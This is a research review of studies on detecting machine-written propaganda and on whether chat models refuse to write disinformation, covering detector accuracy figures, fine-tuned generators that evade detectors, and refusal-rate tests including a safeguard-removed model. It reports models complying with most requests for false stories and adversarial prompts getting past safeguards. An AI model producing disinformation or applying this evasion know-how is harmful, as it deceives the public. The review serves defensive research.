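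In the first experiment, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and people labelled each sensible answer as true or false. The researchers then trained a Grover detector to find the false ones. It was 71% accurate, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of this accuracy came from the way answers were labelled. An answer counted as false if it contained any false statement, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length was 56% accurate. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

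In the second experiment, the researchers inverted statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or removing words such as "not". The detector was 53% accurate when they inverted two statements, which is hardly better than guessing, and only 65% accurate when they inverted ten.

The same kind of detector did very well at detecting machine authorship, so the failure on falsehoods wasn't due to a weak detector. After training on examples, it was 94% accurate on whole articles by GPT-2 and 95% accurate on human articles to which GPT-2 had added a single sentence. Without those examples, it was 90% accurate on the whole articles but only 37% accurate on the ones with an added sentence.

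Two volunteers also tried to find the false answers. One had only the text and did slightly worse than the detector. The other could look things up and did much better, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.84 against 0.68. Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference is in the expected direction, because checking a claim requires information that isn't in the text.

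This limits what better detectors could achieve, for specialised and general models alike. Journalists now have ordinary reasons to use AI, so treating every machine-written news article as suspicious is less reasonable than it might have been in 2019. Commercial detectors are starting to make finer distinctions. Adam and colleagues trained GPTZero to recognise "polished" text, which a person wrote and an AI then edited. It correctly labelled about 90% of 4,631 such texts and labelled about 5% as machine-written. This could spare some honest writers an accusation, but it doesn't show whether their articles are true. A propagandist could also write a false story by hand and have an AI polish it.

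A detector can look for propaganda techniques instead of machine authorship. *When Agents Persuade* used a classifier that labels an article as propaganda whether a person or a model wrote it. It flagged 99% of the propaganda articles generated for the study with GPT-4o and with Mistral 3, and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. Human annotators agreed with its labels on over 90% of a sample of Llama's articles. But the classifier also flagged 14% of Llama's ordinary articles and 24% of Mistral's, and the misclassified Llama articles tended to use more rhetorical techniques. Opinion columns use these techniques too, so a platform couldn't safely remove articles on this basis. The classifier also wouldn't help detect a false article that was calm and plausible.

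### A specialised generator of Italian news

*AI "News" Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on a specialised news generator more directly than any of the studies described so far. A content farm is a website full of cheap articles published mainly to earn advertising money. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found 49 content farms that ran on AI in May 2023 and 840 by June 2024. These sites are not necessarily part of an influence operation, but a propagandist who wanted a fake local newspaper would need much the same model.

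The researchers fine-tuned Meta's original Llama models, which had been trained mostly on English, on Italian news. They then asked 93 native Italian speakers to judge whether a person or a machine had written passages that continued real articles. Fine-tuning lowered the raters' accuracy from 74% to 64% for the larger Llama and from 83% to 70% for the smaller one. Part of this drop occurred because the models sometimes switched to English mid-article before fine-tuning, which gave them away. Fine-tuning would have made less difference to a newer general model that already wrote good Italian.

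Software did better than the raters when it could use the generator's own probabilities. With them, DetectGPT, the slower predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, was about 80% accurate on the larger fine-tuned model. Its AUROC was five or six points higher than before fine-tuning. So fine-tuning didn't hide the text from a defender who had the generator, though a real defender wouldn't have it.

The researchers therefore tried two approaches that don't require the generator. The first was to train classifiers on labelled articles from newer fine-tuned models. With 8,000 examples, half of them machine-written, the best type of classifier was 84–92% accurate. With 4,000 it was 81–86% accurate, and with 2,000 most versions were about as accurate as guessing. A new website might mislead readers before it had published enough articles to train a classifier, and someone would first have to establish that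 a machine had written them.

The second approach was to build a proxy, the defender's own imitation of the generator. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models on the full set of Italian news to act as generators. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same three models on only 3% of the articles and used these copies as measurement models for DetectGPT. The table gives the AUROC for each pairing of generator and proxy.

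| Defender's proxy | Generator: Llama 2 (13B) | Generator: Llama 2 (7B) | Generator: Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Detection worked reasonably well when the proxy and the generator started from the same base model, but otherwise it was often close to guessing, even between two sizes of Llama 2 trained on the same news. The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning. Without any fine-tuning, the correct base model scored between 0.68 and 0.75, higher than any mismatched proxy in the table. Averaging the scores of all three proxies gave 0.66–0.73, which is some help to a defender who doesn't know which base model to use, but the researchers doubted that this would work with dozens of candidates.

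This result is mixed evidence on whether separate research is needed. It supports the claim that a private fine-tuned generator can escape detectors that don't have its probabilities. But the main obstacle was not knowing the base model, and a defender faces the same obstacle with an unaltered general model. The defender needs a way to identify the base model from its text. *Propaganda Forensics*, the CopyCop study mentioned earlier, is an attempt to do this for a real campaign.

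The study is also limited because its articles were ordinary news rather than propaganda and its detectors dated from 2024 or earlier. Trained detectors in particular have since improved a great deal.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on text from current general-purpose models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on 200 human-written texts and 200 texts from recent frontier models. The texts included news articles, research abstracts, Wikipedia pages and Reddit posts. Neither detector made an error. With samples of this size, a perfect score is still compatible with an error rate of about 1.5%, and news made up only part of each sample.

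Adam and colleagues report a larger test of GPTZero, on texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. It used 1,000 human-written and 1,000 machine-written texts in each of five genres: scientific abstracts, creative writing, essays, paper reviews and product reviews. GPTZero detected over 97% of the machine-written texts in every genre, with a false positive rate below 1%. The test didn't include news, but GPTZero would probably do well there too, because the company had trained it on 16 million news documents.

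The same test suggests that detectors based on word probabilities have become less effective over time. At a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars caught 42% of the machine-written essays, 1.2% of the product reviews and none of the abstracts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 33% of the essays and almost none of the product reviews. Adam and colleagues explain that both detectors measure the text with older open models, which no longer resemble the models that generate it. Here, ordinary progress in general models caused the mismatch described in the perplexity example, without anyone specialising a generator.

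This was a company's test of its own product, and the comparison with Binoculars wasn't entirely fair, because Adam and colleagues ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models rather than the Falcon models that Hans and colleagues had chosen. But a different pair of old models seems unlikely to close a gap this large. The gap also changes how one should read the *Washington Post* test, in which Binoculars made the fewest mistakes, because all the articles in that test were human-written and a detector that called everything human would have got a perfect score.

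Smaller trained classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar news. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested three on local news, a genre propagandists like to imitate, using machine-written articles from Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. One classifier caught every machine-written article but also flagged 520 of the 1,199 human ones, or 43%. The other two wrongly flagged only one human article each but missed more than half of the machine-written ones. The first classifier still had the highest accuracy, at 89%, because the test contained about three machine-written articles for every human one. It would be the worst of the three on a real news platform, where most articles are human-written.

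Machine-written news is also harder to detect in languages other than English. *CEAID* (2025) compared detectors on news and social media in seven Central European languages. For news, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.79 in Hungarian to 0.91 in Slovenian. Detectors fine-tuned on suitable examples did best. *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025) found that fine-tuned detectors did better on news than on social media posts when the material was familiar. On two unfamiliar datasets, its best detector caught 52% and 83% of the machine-written texts, with a false positive rate of 5%. Influence operations often target countries whose languages get less attention from detector companies, so results in English probably make the defender's position look better than it is.

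Almost all of this recent work used general-purpose models to write the test articles. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) is an exception. It shifted the writing style of language models to make their news articles harder to detect, then tested the articles on several detectors, including Binoculars. Adam and colleagues, citing Dawkins and colleagues, acknowledge that a model fine-tuned for a particular field can make detection harder for both trained and statistical detectors, but they didn't include such a model among their generators. Their closest test used 1,000 machine-written texts altered by paraphrasing tools and by commercial services for evading detectors. GPTZero caught 93.5% of these and Pangram 49.7%. Some of the services may use fine-tuned models, but their methods are secret.

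This leaves out the most useful comparison for deciding whether specialised news generators need their own detectors. Someone would need to have a current base model write news articles before and after fine-tuning, then run the best commercial detectors on both sets. If the detectors caught 98% of the first set, the case for separate detectors would be weak, at least for news, if they also caught 95% of the second, and strong if they caught only 40%. Puccetti and colleagues have published about 15,000 passages from their fine-tuned models, so anyone with access to a commercial detector could start with those, although the models are now several years old.

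## Experiments on detecting short social media posts

Dawkins and colleagues had the same models write short posts before and after fine-tuning and ran the same detectors on both sets, a comparison missing from the research on news. Astroturfing campaigns mostly need short posts, which are also a harder test for detectors than articles. A post on X often has only twenty or thirty words, and people fill their posts with slang, typing mistakes and hashtags that rarely appear in a newspaper.

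### Posts before and after fine-tuning

The researchers collected 11,000 English posts that people had written on X, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics such as abortion, Brexit, climate change, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. They used only posts from before March 2022, when few would have been machine-written. They then generated 505,159 posts on the same topics.

Four general models wrote these posts: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and two small open-weight Llama models from Meta. In some tests the models reworded a human post. In the main test they were given only a short description of a human post's topic and stance, and wrote a new post to match. Each human post therefore had a machine-written counterpart that made roughly the same point, so a detector couldn't identify the machine-written posts by topic alone.

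Next, the researchers fine-tuned all four models on ordinary tweets, using a smaller and a larger set for each. Each fine-tuned model cost between 3 cents and $26 and took at most about three hours to make. The researchers were imagining an operator who wants natural-looking posts and keeps the model private, but makes no special effort to beat detectors.

The experiments tested detectors either with complete knowledge of the generator or off the shelf. With complete knowledge, statistical detectors could use the generator's word probabilities if its weights were available, and a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, was trained on thousands of posts from the same generator it was tested on. The table compares this classifier, which was the best detector with complete knowledge, to GPTZero used off the shelf. The tests were balanced, and the fine-tuned models in the table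 are those trained on the larger set of tweets.

| Model that wrote the posts | Trained classifier, before fine-tuning | Trained classifier, after | GPTZero, before fine-tuning | GPTZero, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |

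The trained classifier made almost no mistakes on posts from models that hadn't been fine-tuned, so the posts' short length alone can't explain the failures after fine-tuning. It correctly classified posts from the fine-tuned GPT-4o only 71.6% of the time, even though it had trained on that model's output. GPTZero did no better than guessing on any of the fine-tuned models. Among off-the-shelf detectors, the best result on a fine-tuned model was 61%, by Binoculars on one of the Llama models.

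The 71.6% figure is for posts with all links and mentions of other users removed. Dawkins and colleagues removed them because the fine-tuned models were bad at inventing realistic ones. With them left in, accuracy on the fine-tuned GPT-4o was 79.2%. The researchers reasoned that a competent operator could add real links and names separately. That seems right, but a careless operator would be easier to catch than the table suggests.

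The results also cover only English, one platform and two families of models. Dawkins and colleagues expect them to hold for platforms with similarly short posts, such as Threads and Bluesky, and think detectors may do better on Reddit, where posts are longer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and both generators and detectors have improved since. GPTZero's high recent scores, described in the previous section, came from tests without fine-tuned generators, so they don't show whether it can now detect posts written by such models.

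### Why an earlier benchmark was more optimistic

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached a much more optimistic conclusion. It used 472,097 texts in 22 languages. People had written about 58,000 of them on Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, and seven language models produced the rest by paraphrasing each human text three times in a row.

Detectors trained on this collection reached an AUROC of up to 0.98, compared with about 0.72 to 0.76 for the better off-the-shelf detectors. Macko and colleagues concluded that the short, informal style of social media did not prevent training a good detector. The platform mattered more than length. Discord's texts were the shortest, with a median of nine words, yet they were the easiest to classify. Gab's were the hardest, perhaps because its users post more abuse. Detectors trained only on Discord averaged 0.82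 on Twitter, while those trained only on Telegram averaged 0.95 there.

*MultiSocial* differs from the later study mainly in having no fine-tuned generators. Its three rounds of paraphrasing may also have made detection easier. When Dawkins and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4o, the trained classifier was 90% accurate after one round and 94% after three, presumably because each round replaced more of the person's wording with the model's. They doubted that a real campaign would work this way, since each post requires finding a human post to start from and making three requests.

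In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that the benchmark was too easy. They trained a classifier on the *MultiSocial* texts and then tested it on posts by real Twitter bots, which other researchers had identified because the bots' messages revealed that a language model was writing them. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.974 on *MultiSocial* to 0.582 on the real bots. Another detector fell from 0.999 on the kind of data it had trained on to 0.620. The detectors had learned to recognise paraphrased and edited text, but the bots wrote a different kind of text, so these failures did not require a secretly fine-tuned generator.

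### Human judges

Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check whether fine-tuning had left odd traces that software misses but people notice. One group judged human posts mixed with posts from the ordinary GPT-4o, and the other judged human posts mixed with posts from the fine-tuned version.

The researchers planted two giveaways in each person's list, including a post whose writer claimed to be an AI assistant without personal opinions. They discarded the answers of 94 people who marked at least one of these as human. The remaining judges were 61.2% accurate on lists that included the ordinary model's posts and 53.9% accurate on lists that included the fine-tuned model's, a statistically significant difference. Humans wrote about 54% of the posts judged in the fine-tuned model's lists, so someone who answered "human" every time would have done equally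 well on them.

The judges said they expected machine-written posts to be formal, neutral, grammatical, generic and full of emojis and hashtags. These clues helped somewhat with posts from the ordinary GPT-4o but were misleading for posts from the fine-tuned version.

More experienced readers might do better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that panels of five such people, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only one of 300 articles, including some that had been paraphrased or "humanised" to avoid detection. But an article gives a reader far more evidence than a post, and the panels relied heavily on words that chatbots overuse, which fine-tuning on tweets is likely to remove. The result justifies repeating the experiment on posts with expert judges, but it gives little reason to expect that they would catch a fine-tuned model.

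### Learning to write like everyone else

Dawkins and colleagues measured how the models' writing changed. For each feature, such as the number of emojis, they compared machine-written posts with human ones using an effect size:

R = P(machine-written post has more) − P(human post has more)

The probabilities refer to one post drawn at random from each group. R is 1 if every machine-written post has more of the feature than every human post, and 0 if neither group tends to have more. Fine-tuning GPT-4o lowered R from 0.92 to 0.05 for emojis, from 0.60 to 0.08 for length, and from 0.39 to −0.02 for contractions. Hashtags were an exception, as the ordinary model tended to use more of them than people did (R = 0.26) and the fine-tuned model tended to use fewer (R = −0.29).

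About 3.5% of the human posts contained profanity, while the ordinary models almost never swore. After fine-tuning, the models swore at close to the human rate, although the tweets they were trained on had passed OpenAI's moderation filter for training data.

The models learned this style from everyday tweets in a different dataset from the political posts in the test, so training on propaganda can't explain the loss of accuracy. This supports the earlier argument that the research gap concerns fine-tuned models in general, including a retailer's customer service model.

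Missing a fake crowd does far more harm than missing a retailer's replies to customers, which is a reason to spend more on detection and to test it on political posts. But that doesn't show that a detector for propaganda would have to work differently from a detector for other fine-tuned text. To test this, someone would need to fine-tune one copy of a model on everyday posts and another on posts from exposed influence operations, then compare how well detectors do on each. Fine-tuning on propaganda could even make a model easier to catch, if the original operators wrote in a stilted or repetitive way.

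Earlier research on detection had included fine-tuned generators, although Dawkins and colleagues believed it had not. Puccetti and colleagues had used them for Italian news, and Tuck and Verma (2024), in *Unmasking the Imposters*, had used them for tweets. Tuck and Verma fine-tuned several open-weight models on public research collections of tweets, some gathered to study irony or hate speech, and included models with and without safeguards. This design can separate the effect of learning a platform's style from the effect of losing refusals.

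Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) later found, in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, that style imitation also makes detectors less reliable outside politics. When models imitated a personal writing style, detectors became unstable and often rated human text as more likely to be machine-written than the imitations. The researchers traced this to features that normally indicate machine authorship but indicate human authorship once a model is imitating someone. A detector that relies on these features does worse than random guessing on such text.

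### Does fine-tuning always help?

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent check on Dawkins and colleagues, though its purpose was to find out whether social scientists can use language models as stand-ins for people. The researchers had nine open-weight models write replies in the style of particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell these replies from real ones.

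When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was at least 85% accurate for every model on every platform. The best imitation methods lowered this to between 70% and 80%, and X was the hardest platform. Dawkins and colleagues found similar results with a trained classifier and fine-tuned generators, although the two teams used mostly different models. Both found that imitation makes posts much harder to detect but leaves some differences that a classifier can learn if it has examples from the generator.

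The studies disagree about fine-tuning. Pagan and colleagues found that it had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect. Giving a model examples of the user's posts worked more consistently. An operator may therefore get part of the benefit from an ordinary model with suitable instructions, which weakens the case for treating fine-tuned generators as a special class.

Two differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, to models that already had examples of the user's writing, so there was less left for it to improve. They also included models that had not been trained to act as assistants. Fine-tuning was most likely to make these models worse, while it tended to help the assistants. All four models in the Dawkins study were assistants. Fine-tuning on tweets may mainly remove the polite, tidy manner that developers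 give to assistants, so a model without this manner may have little to gain.

Pagan and colleagues also found that as replies became harder to detect, they became less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. On Reddit, the median similarity score fell from 0.25 to 0.20, where 1 is the highest possible similarity. This matters less to a propagandist, who only needs the post to support the right side, than to a social scientist who wants to simulate a particular person. The researchers didn't measure whether the replies stayed on message.

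### Training a detector on a similar model

A real defender won't have the operator's private model but could build a similar one. To find out how similar the two must be, Dawkins and colleagues trained the classifier on posts from one model and tested it on posts from another.

Posts from unmodified models were almost useless for training a classifier to detect posts from fine-tuned models. A classifier trained on them was only 50–56% accurate on posts from any fine-tuned model. Posts from closely related fine-tuned models worked better, but not as well as the target model's own posts. For one fine-tuned version of the smallest Llama, the classifier was 86.4% accurate when trained on that model's own posts and 78.2% accurate when trained on posts from a version that differed only in having learned from more tweets.

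Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible with these methods if the operator keeps the exact model private, even if the defender has a close relative of it. Their results seem less discouraging than that. For posts from the small Llama, training the classifier on the relative's posts instead lowered its accuracy from 36 points above guessing to about 28. For the generator that was hardest to detect, the GPT-4o model with more fine-tuning, training on the best relative reduced accuracy only from 71.9% to 69.4%. Even training on posts from a fine-tuned Llama model, made by a different company, gave 67.0%, compared with 50.5% for training on posts from the unmodified GPT-4o.

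Most of the difficulty with that generator was therefore present even when the exact model was available for training the detector. The large gain came from training the detector with fine-tuned models of some kind instead of ordinary ones. This is encouraging, because a defender can make fine-tuned models as cheaply as an operator can. However, all the fine-tuned models in these tests were trained on the same collection of tweets and received the same instructions, and the classifier saw human posts from the same sources in training and testing. A defender who had to guess the tweets, instructions and sources would probably do worse.

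Statistical detectors transferred less well. On posts from the same fine-tuned Llama, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.815 using that model's own probabilities, 0.690 using its close relative's and 0.720 using the unmodified original's. The original was a slightly better substitute than the relative in three of the four such tests on Llama models. On posts from the more heavily fine-tuned GPT-4o, no available substitute scored above 0.53. By contrast, a substitute that shared the generator's base model had worked reasonably well on Italian news, perhaps because the detector had more words to average over in the longer texts.

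One response would be to build a separate detector for every model. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes an ensemble of 21 detectors, each trained to recognise a single model's output. According to the study, running one text through more than 700,000 detectors would be unreasonable. A private model also wouldn't have a detector.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomHunter*, tried instead to detect whole families of models. They noticed that fine-tuned copies of the same original assign similar probabilities to the words of a text, even after learning about different subjects. Their detector runs each text through three original models, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, and records the probability that each gives to every word. It estimates from these patterns how likely the text is to come from each family, then combines three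 specialised judgements:

P(machine-written) = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃

Each w is the estimated probability that the text belongs to one family, and each q is the output of the part of the detector that specialises in that family. If the estimated probability that the text came from Llama is 80%, the output of the Llama specialist gets 80% of the weight.

To see how well the detector works on private models, Shi and colleagues trained it on models they had fine-tuned on some subjects, then tested it on models fine-tuned on a different subject. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.5% of the machine-written texts. Four commercial detectors caught 33% to 70%. The family estimates were often wrong, with F1 scores between 0.48 and 0.98, so the detector apparently doesn't need to identify the family exactly.

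This is probably the best evidence so far that defenders can prepare for private fine-tuned models without access to them. But the texts were scientific abstracts and answers to questions, which are mostly longer and more formal than tweets. The test set had fewer than 1,000 human-written texts, so the false positive rate depends on a few errors. All the generators came from the three model families that the detector already covered. The method also needs a family's original weights, which OpenAI doesn't publish for GPT-4o. The method isn't specific to propaganda or to any other use of a fine-tuned model.

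### From single posts to accounts

Accuracy on a balanced test says little about how many flags would be correct on a real platform, where most posts are probably human. The correct share is:

correct share = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of all posts that are machine-written, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector is right 71.6% of the time on both kinds. It correctly flags 358 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 2,698 of the 9,500 human posts, or 28.4%. Only about 12% of its flags are right, so a moderator who removed every flagged post would remove more than seven human posts for each machine-written one.

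A platform could require stronger evidence before flagging a post. When Dawkins and colleagues held the false positive rate at 1%, the trained classifier caught 12.9% of posts from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, compared with every post from the ordinary version. In the same example, it would correctly flag about 65 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 95 human ones. About 40% of its flags would now be right, but it would miss about 435 of the 500 machine-written posts. At the same false positive rate, GPTZero caught only 0.5% of the fine-tuned model's posts, less than the 1% of human posts it wrongly flagged.

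Weak evidence about single posts can add up to strong evidence about an account, for much the same reason that the Middlebury researchers thought a weak detector could expose a network. Suppose each account has 20 posts, a machine wrote either all or none of them, and the platform investigates any account with at least three flags. If errors are independent, a platform using the classifier that catches 12.9% of machine-written posts would investigate about 49% of the automated accounts and only 0.1% of the human ones. Among 10,000 accounts, 500 of them automated, it would investigate about 243 automated accounts and about 10 human ones. This wouldn't work with GPTZero's results, because an automated account would get no more flags than a human one.

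Dawkins and colleagues didn't test this, because they looked only at the text of individual posts, without account information. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested it, though with different generators. They first built more realistic training data than *MultiSocial*'s. They had a language model describe thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users, across 17 languages, based on each user's past messages. Two open-weight models then wrote what each user might have said at a particular point in a discussion. In about half the cases, the researchers also gave the generators the user's messages from similar discussions, which made the output harder to detect.

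The best detector trained on this material reached an AUROC of 0.969 on new users from the same collection. Its AUROC was 0.920 on posts of up to 50 characters and 0.990 on posts of more than 150. On single posts by the real Twitter bots, however, the new detectors scored only about 0.72. This was better than the 0.582 of the detector trained on *MultiSocial*, but too low for judging individual posts.

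The results improved greatly when the researchers averaged the scores of all the posts from each account. The best detector's AUROC on the real bots rose from 0.720 to 0.989, and with only 20 posts per account it was already about 0.97. A simple model suggests how much each extra post contributes. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and errors are independent, averaging n posts should give

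AUROC<sub>n</sub> = Φ(√n × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(AUROC<sub>1</sub>))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Starting from 0.72, 20 posts should give about 0.995. The actual 0.97 is what one would expect from about ten independent posts. This makes sense, because people have habits, and a detector that misjudges someone's style once will tend to misjudge it again. The calculation for accounts with three flags is therefore too optimistic, and a few unlucky people would collect many false flags. The formula also shows that a detector whose AUROC on single posts is 0.5 gains nothing from averaging, however many posts it has.

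The bots in this test were easier to detect than a careful operator's would be. Their own messages had revealed that they were bots, and other researchers had collected their posts by 2023, when language models were much weaker. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may struggle with more advanced bots. They found that text from the larger of their two generators was harder to detect, and they recommend retraining detectors regularly on output from new models.

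Trokhymovych and colleagues used no fine-tuned generators. They argue that fine-tuning a model to impersonate people takes far more resources and is therefore less likely at scale. This may be true if an operator wants a separate model for every fake person. But Dawkins and colleagues spent no more than $26 on a model that learned the platform's general style, and an operator could use one such model for hundreds of accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues themselves suggest adding text from specialised models to future training data.

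An experiment that combined the two studies would be fairly cheap. Researchers could assign a fine-tuned model's posts to simulated accounts, train detectors on the output of other fine-tuned models, and measure how many posts per account the detectors need to identify the text as machine-generated. If 20 were enough, fine-tuning would delay detection but not prevent it. An operator could respond by posting only a few times from each account. The platform would then have to look for links between accounts.

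Even a reliable detection result for an account would show only that a machine wrote its posts. Dawkins and colleagues point out that many people use AI to write clearly in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review each case before a platform punishes the user.

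## Tests of whether general models refuse to write disinformation

Propagandists have no reason to strip a model's safeguards or train their own model if an ordinary chat assistant will write what they ask for. Researchers use refusal tests to check whether it will. They collect false stories, usually ones that fact-checkers have debunked, and ask each model to write an article or post supporting them. They then sort the replies into refusals, text with a warning that it might be false, and text with no warning. The share of replies in the last group is the compliance rate. Some papers call it the "jailbreak rate", although a model can comply without being tricked.

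Some replies are hard to sort because they are neither refusals nor usable propaganda, such as gibberish or an article that argues against the story. Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model sort them, and they check a sample by hand.

*Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which ten models wrote 1,200 articles on 20 false stories. Most of the models supported the stories. Only Falcon, an open-weight model, tended to refuse or disagree, although ChatGPT sometimes did. The models, which are now obsolete, resisted famous hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, more than regional stories, possibly because their training data contained little about the regional ones. A test built from famous hoaxes may therefore still overstate how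 well safeguards would work against a new lie about a small town's mayor, since a model can't refuse a story for being false if it can't identify it as false.

### Disinformation aimed at particular readers

*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models refuse less often when the request specifies an audience. Six models wrote 2,268 articles on six of the stories from the earlier test. Some requests specified no audience, some named one of seven groups, such as students or European conservatives, and some both named and described a group.

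Google's Gemma 2 refused about 66% of requests, Falcon 7% and Llama 3.1 5%. GPT-4o, Mistral Nemo and Vicuna refused 1% or less. Across all six models, the paper gives refusal figures of 5.2% for requests with no audience, 4.5% for those with a named group and 3.5% for those with a described group. These add up to about 13%, the overall refusal rate, so they are probably shares of all the articles in the study. If so, the refusal rate for each kind of request was three times the figure given, falling from about 16% with no audience to about 10% with a described group.

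More than four-fifths of the refusals came from Gemma, so the study mainly shows that personalisation weakened one model's safeguards. The paper reports the same pattern for every model, but three of them almost never refused even without personalisation. Zugecova and colleagues also acknowledge that something else about the personalised requests, such as their length, may have caused the drop in refusals.

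Personalisation made the articles only slightly harder to detect. Three detectors caught an average of 90.9% of the articles written for no particular audience and 87.7% of those written for a described group. The best detector caught 99.6% in every condition. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on detection of the short posts that Dawkins and colleagues tested. Zugecova and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds using only 73 human-written articles, too few to show how often the detectors would wrongly flag human writing.

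Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study*, producing a collection of texts called AI-TRAITS. They gave eight models 324 false narratives and 150 "personas", each describing a target reader's country, generation and political orientation. The models wrote about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. The table shows how often each model complied, excluding texts cut short or in the wrong language.

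| Model | Compliance with no target reader | Compliance with a target reader |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3 | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| All models | 78.2% | 82.2% |

Personalisation raised compliance by four percentage points overall. The paper's headline figure of up to 10 points is the increase for Gemma, while Llama became slightly less compliant. The increase ranged from 0.1 points in Hindi to nearly eight in English. The rates without personalisation matter more to an operator choosing a model, because six of the eight models already complied more than three-quarters of the time.

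Gemma also did the sorting, and its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of 424 texts, with an average F1 score of 0.85. Errors of this size could matter for the overall four-point difference, particularly if Gemma was worse at recognising refusals in personalised texts. They are very unlikely to make a model that usually complies appear to usually refuse.

Refusals also cost an operator very little. The three commercial models in the study charged $2,919 for about 600,000 texts, or roughly half a cent each. If each request costs k and the model complies with a share c of them, the average cost of a text without a refusal or warning is

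cost per usable reply = k / c

At half a cent per request, each compliant response costs about 0.6 cents when the model complies 82% of the time and 0.9 cents when it complies 53% of the time. Software can discard most refusals, so nobody has to read them.

However, this calculation assumes that refusals are random, so that asking again eventually works. Refusals cluster around certain subjects. The models refused about 55% of requests that mentioned Volodymyr Zelensky, and they refused stories about religion, health and crime more often than stories about the economy. Safeguards might therefore block a particular story even when a model's overall refusal rate is low. A company can also close the account of someone who keeps asking.

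### A model with its safeguards removed

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, compared a model whose safeguards had been removed with seven ordinary models. Each score is the percentage of adversarial prompts, designed to get past safeguards, that produced a reply violating the testers' policy.

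| Model | Misinformation | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Safeguard-removed model | 80% | 74.5% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia treat the safeguard-removed model as the most serious risk. The figures support this for harmful content such as criminal planning, where it scored 44 points higher than any ordinary model. For misinformation, it scored only about six points higher than DeepSeek-R1, the most compliant ordinary model. An operator who wanted false news stories would have found it only slightly more willing than DeepSeek-R1, but much more willing than Claude.

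The gap was wider on the subjects that influence operations often use. The safeguard-removed model scored 95% on war and conflict, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 82%. Their scores were 88% and 78% on politics, and 76% and 72% on climate change.

These differences are hard to interpret because the study doesn't state how many prompts it used or who judged the replies. All the overall misinformation scores are multiples of 0.25, which would fit a test of 400 prompts. With that many, a six-point gap would be about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

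A model can also fail a prompt without refusing it. The safeguard-removed model failed on a fifth of the misinformation prompts even though it had no safeguards. In a third category, toxic language, it scored 10% and GPT-5 scored 14.8%, though GPT-5's safeguards are surely no weaker. That model may have misunderstood some prompts or written replies too mild to count, so its scores probably reflect both willingness and ability.

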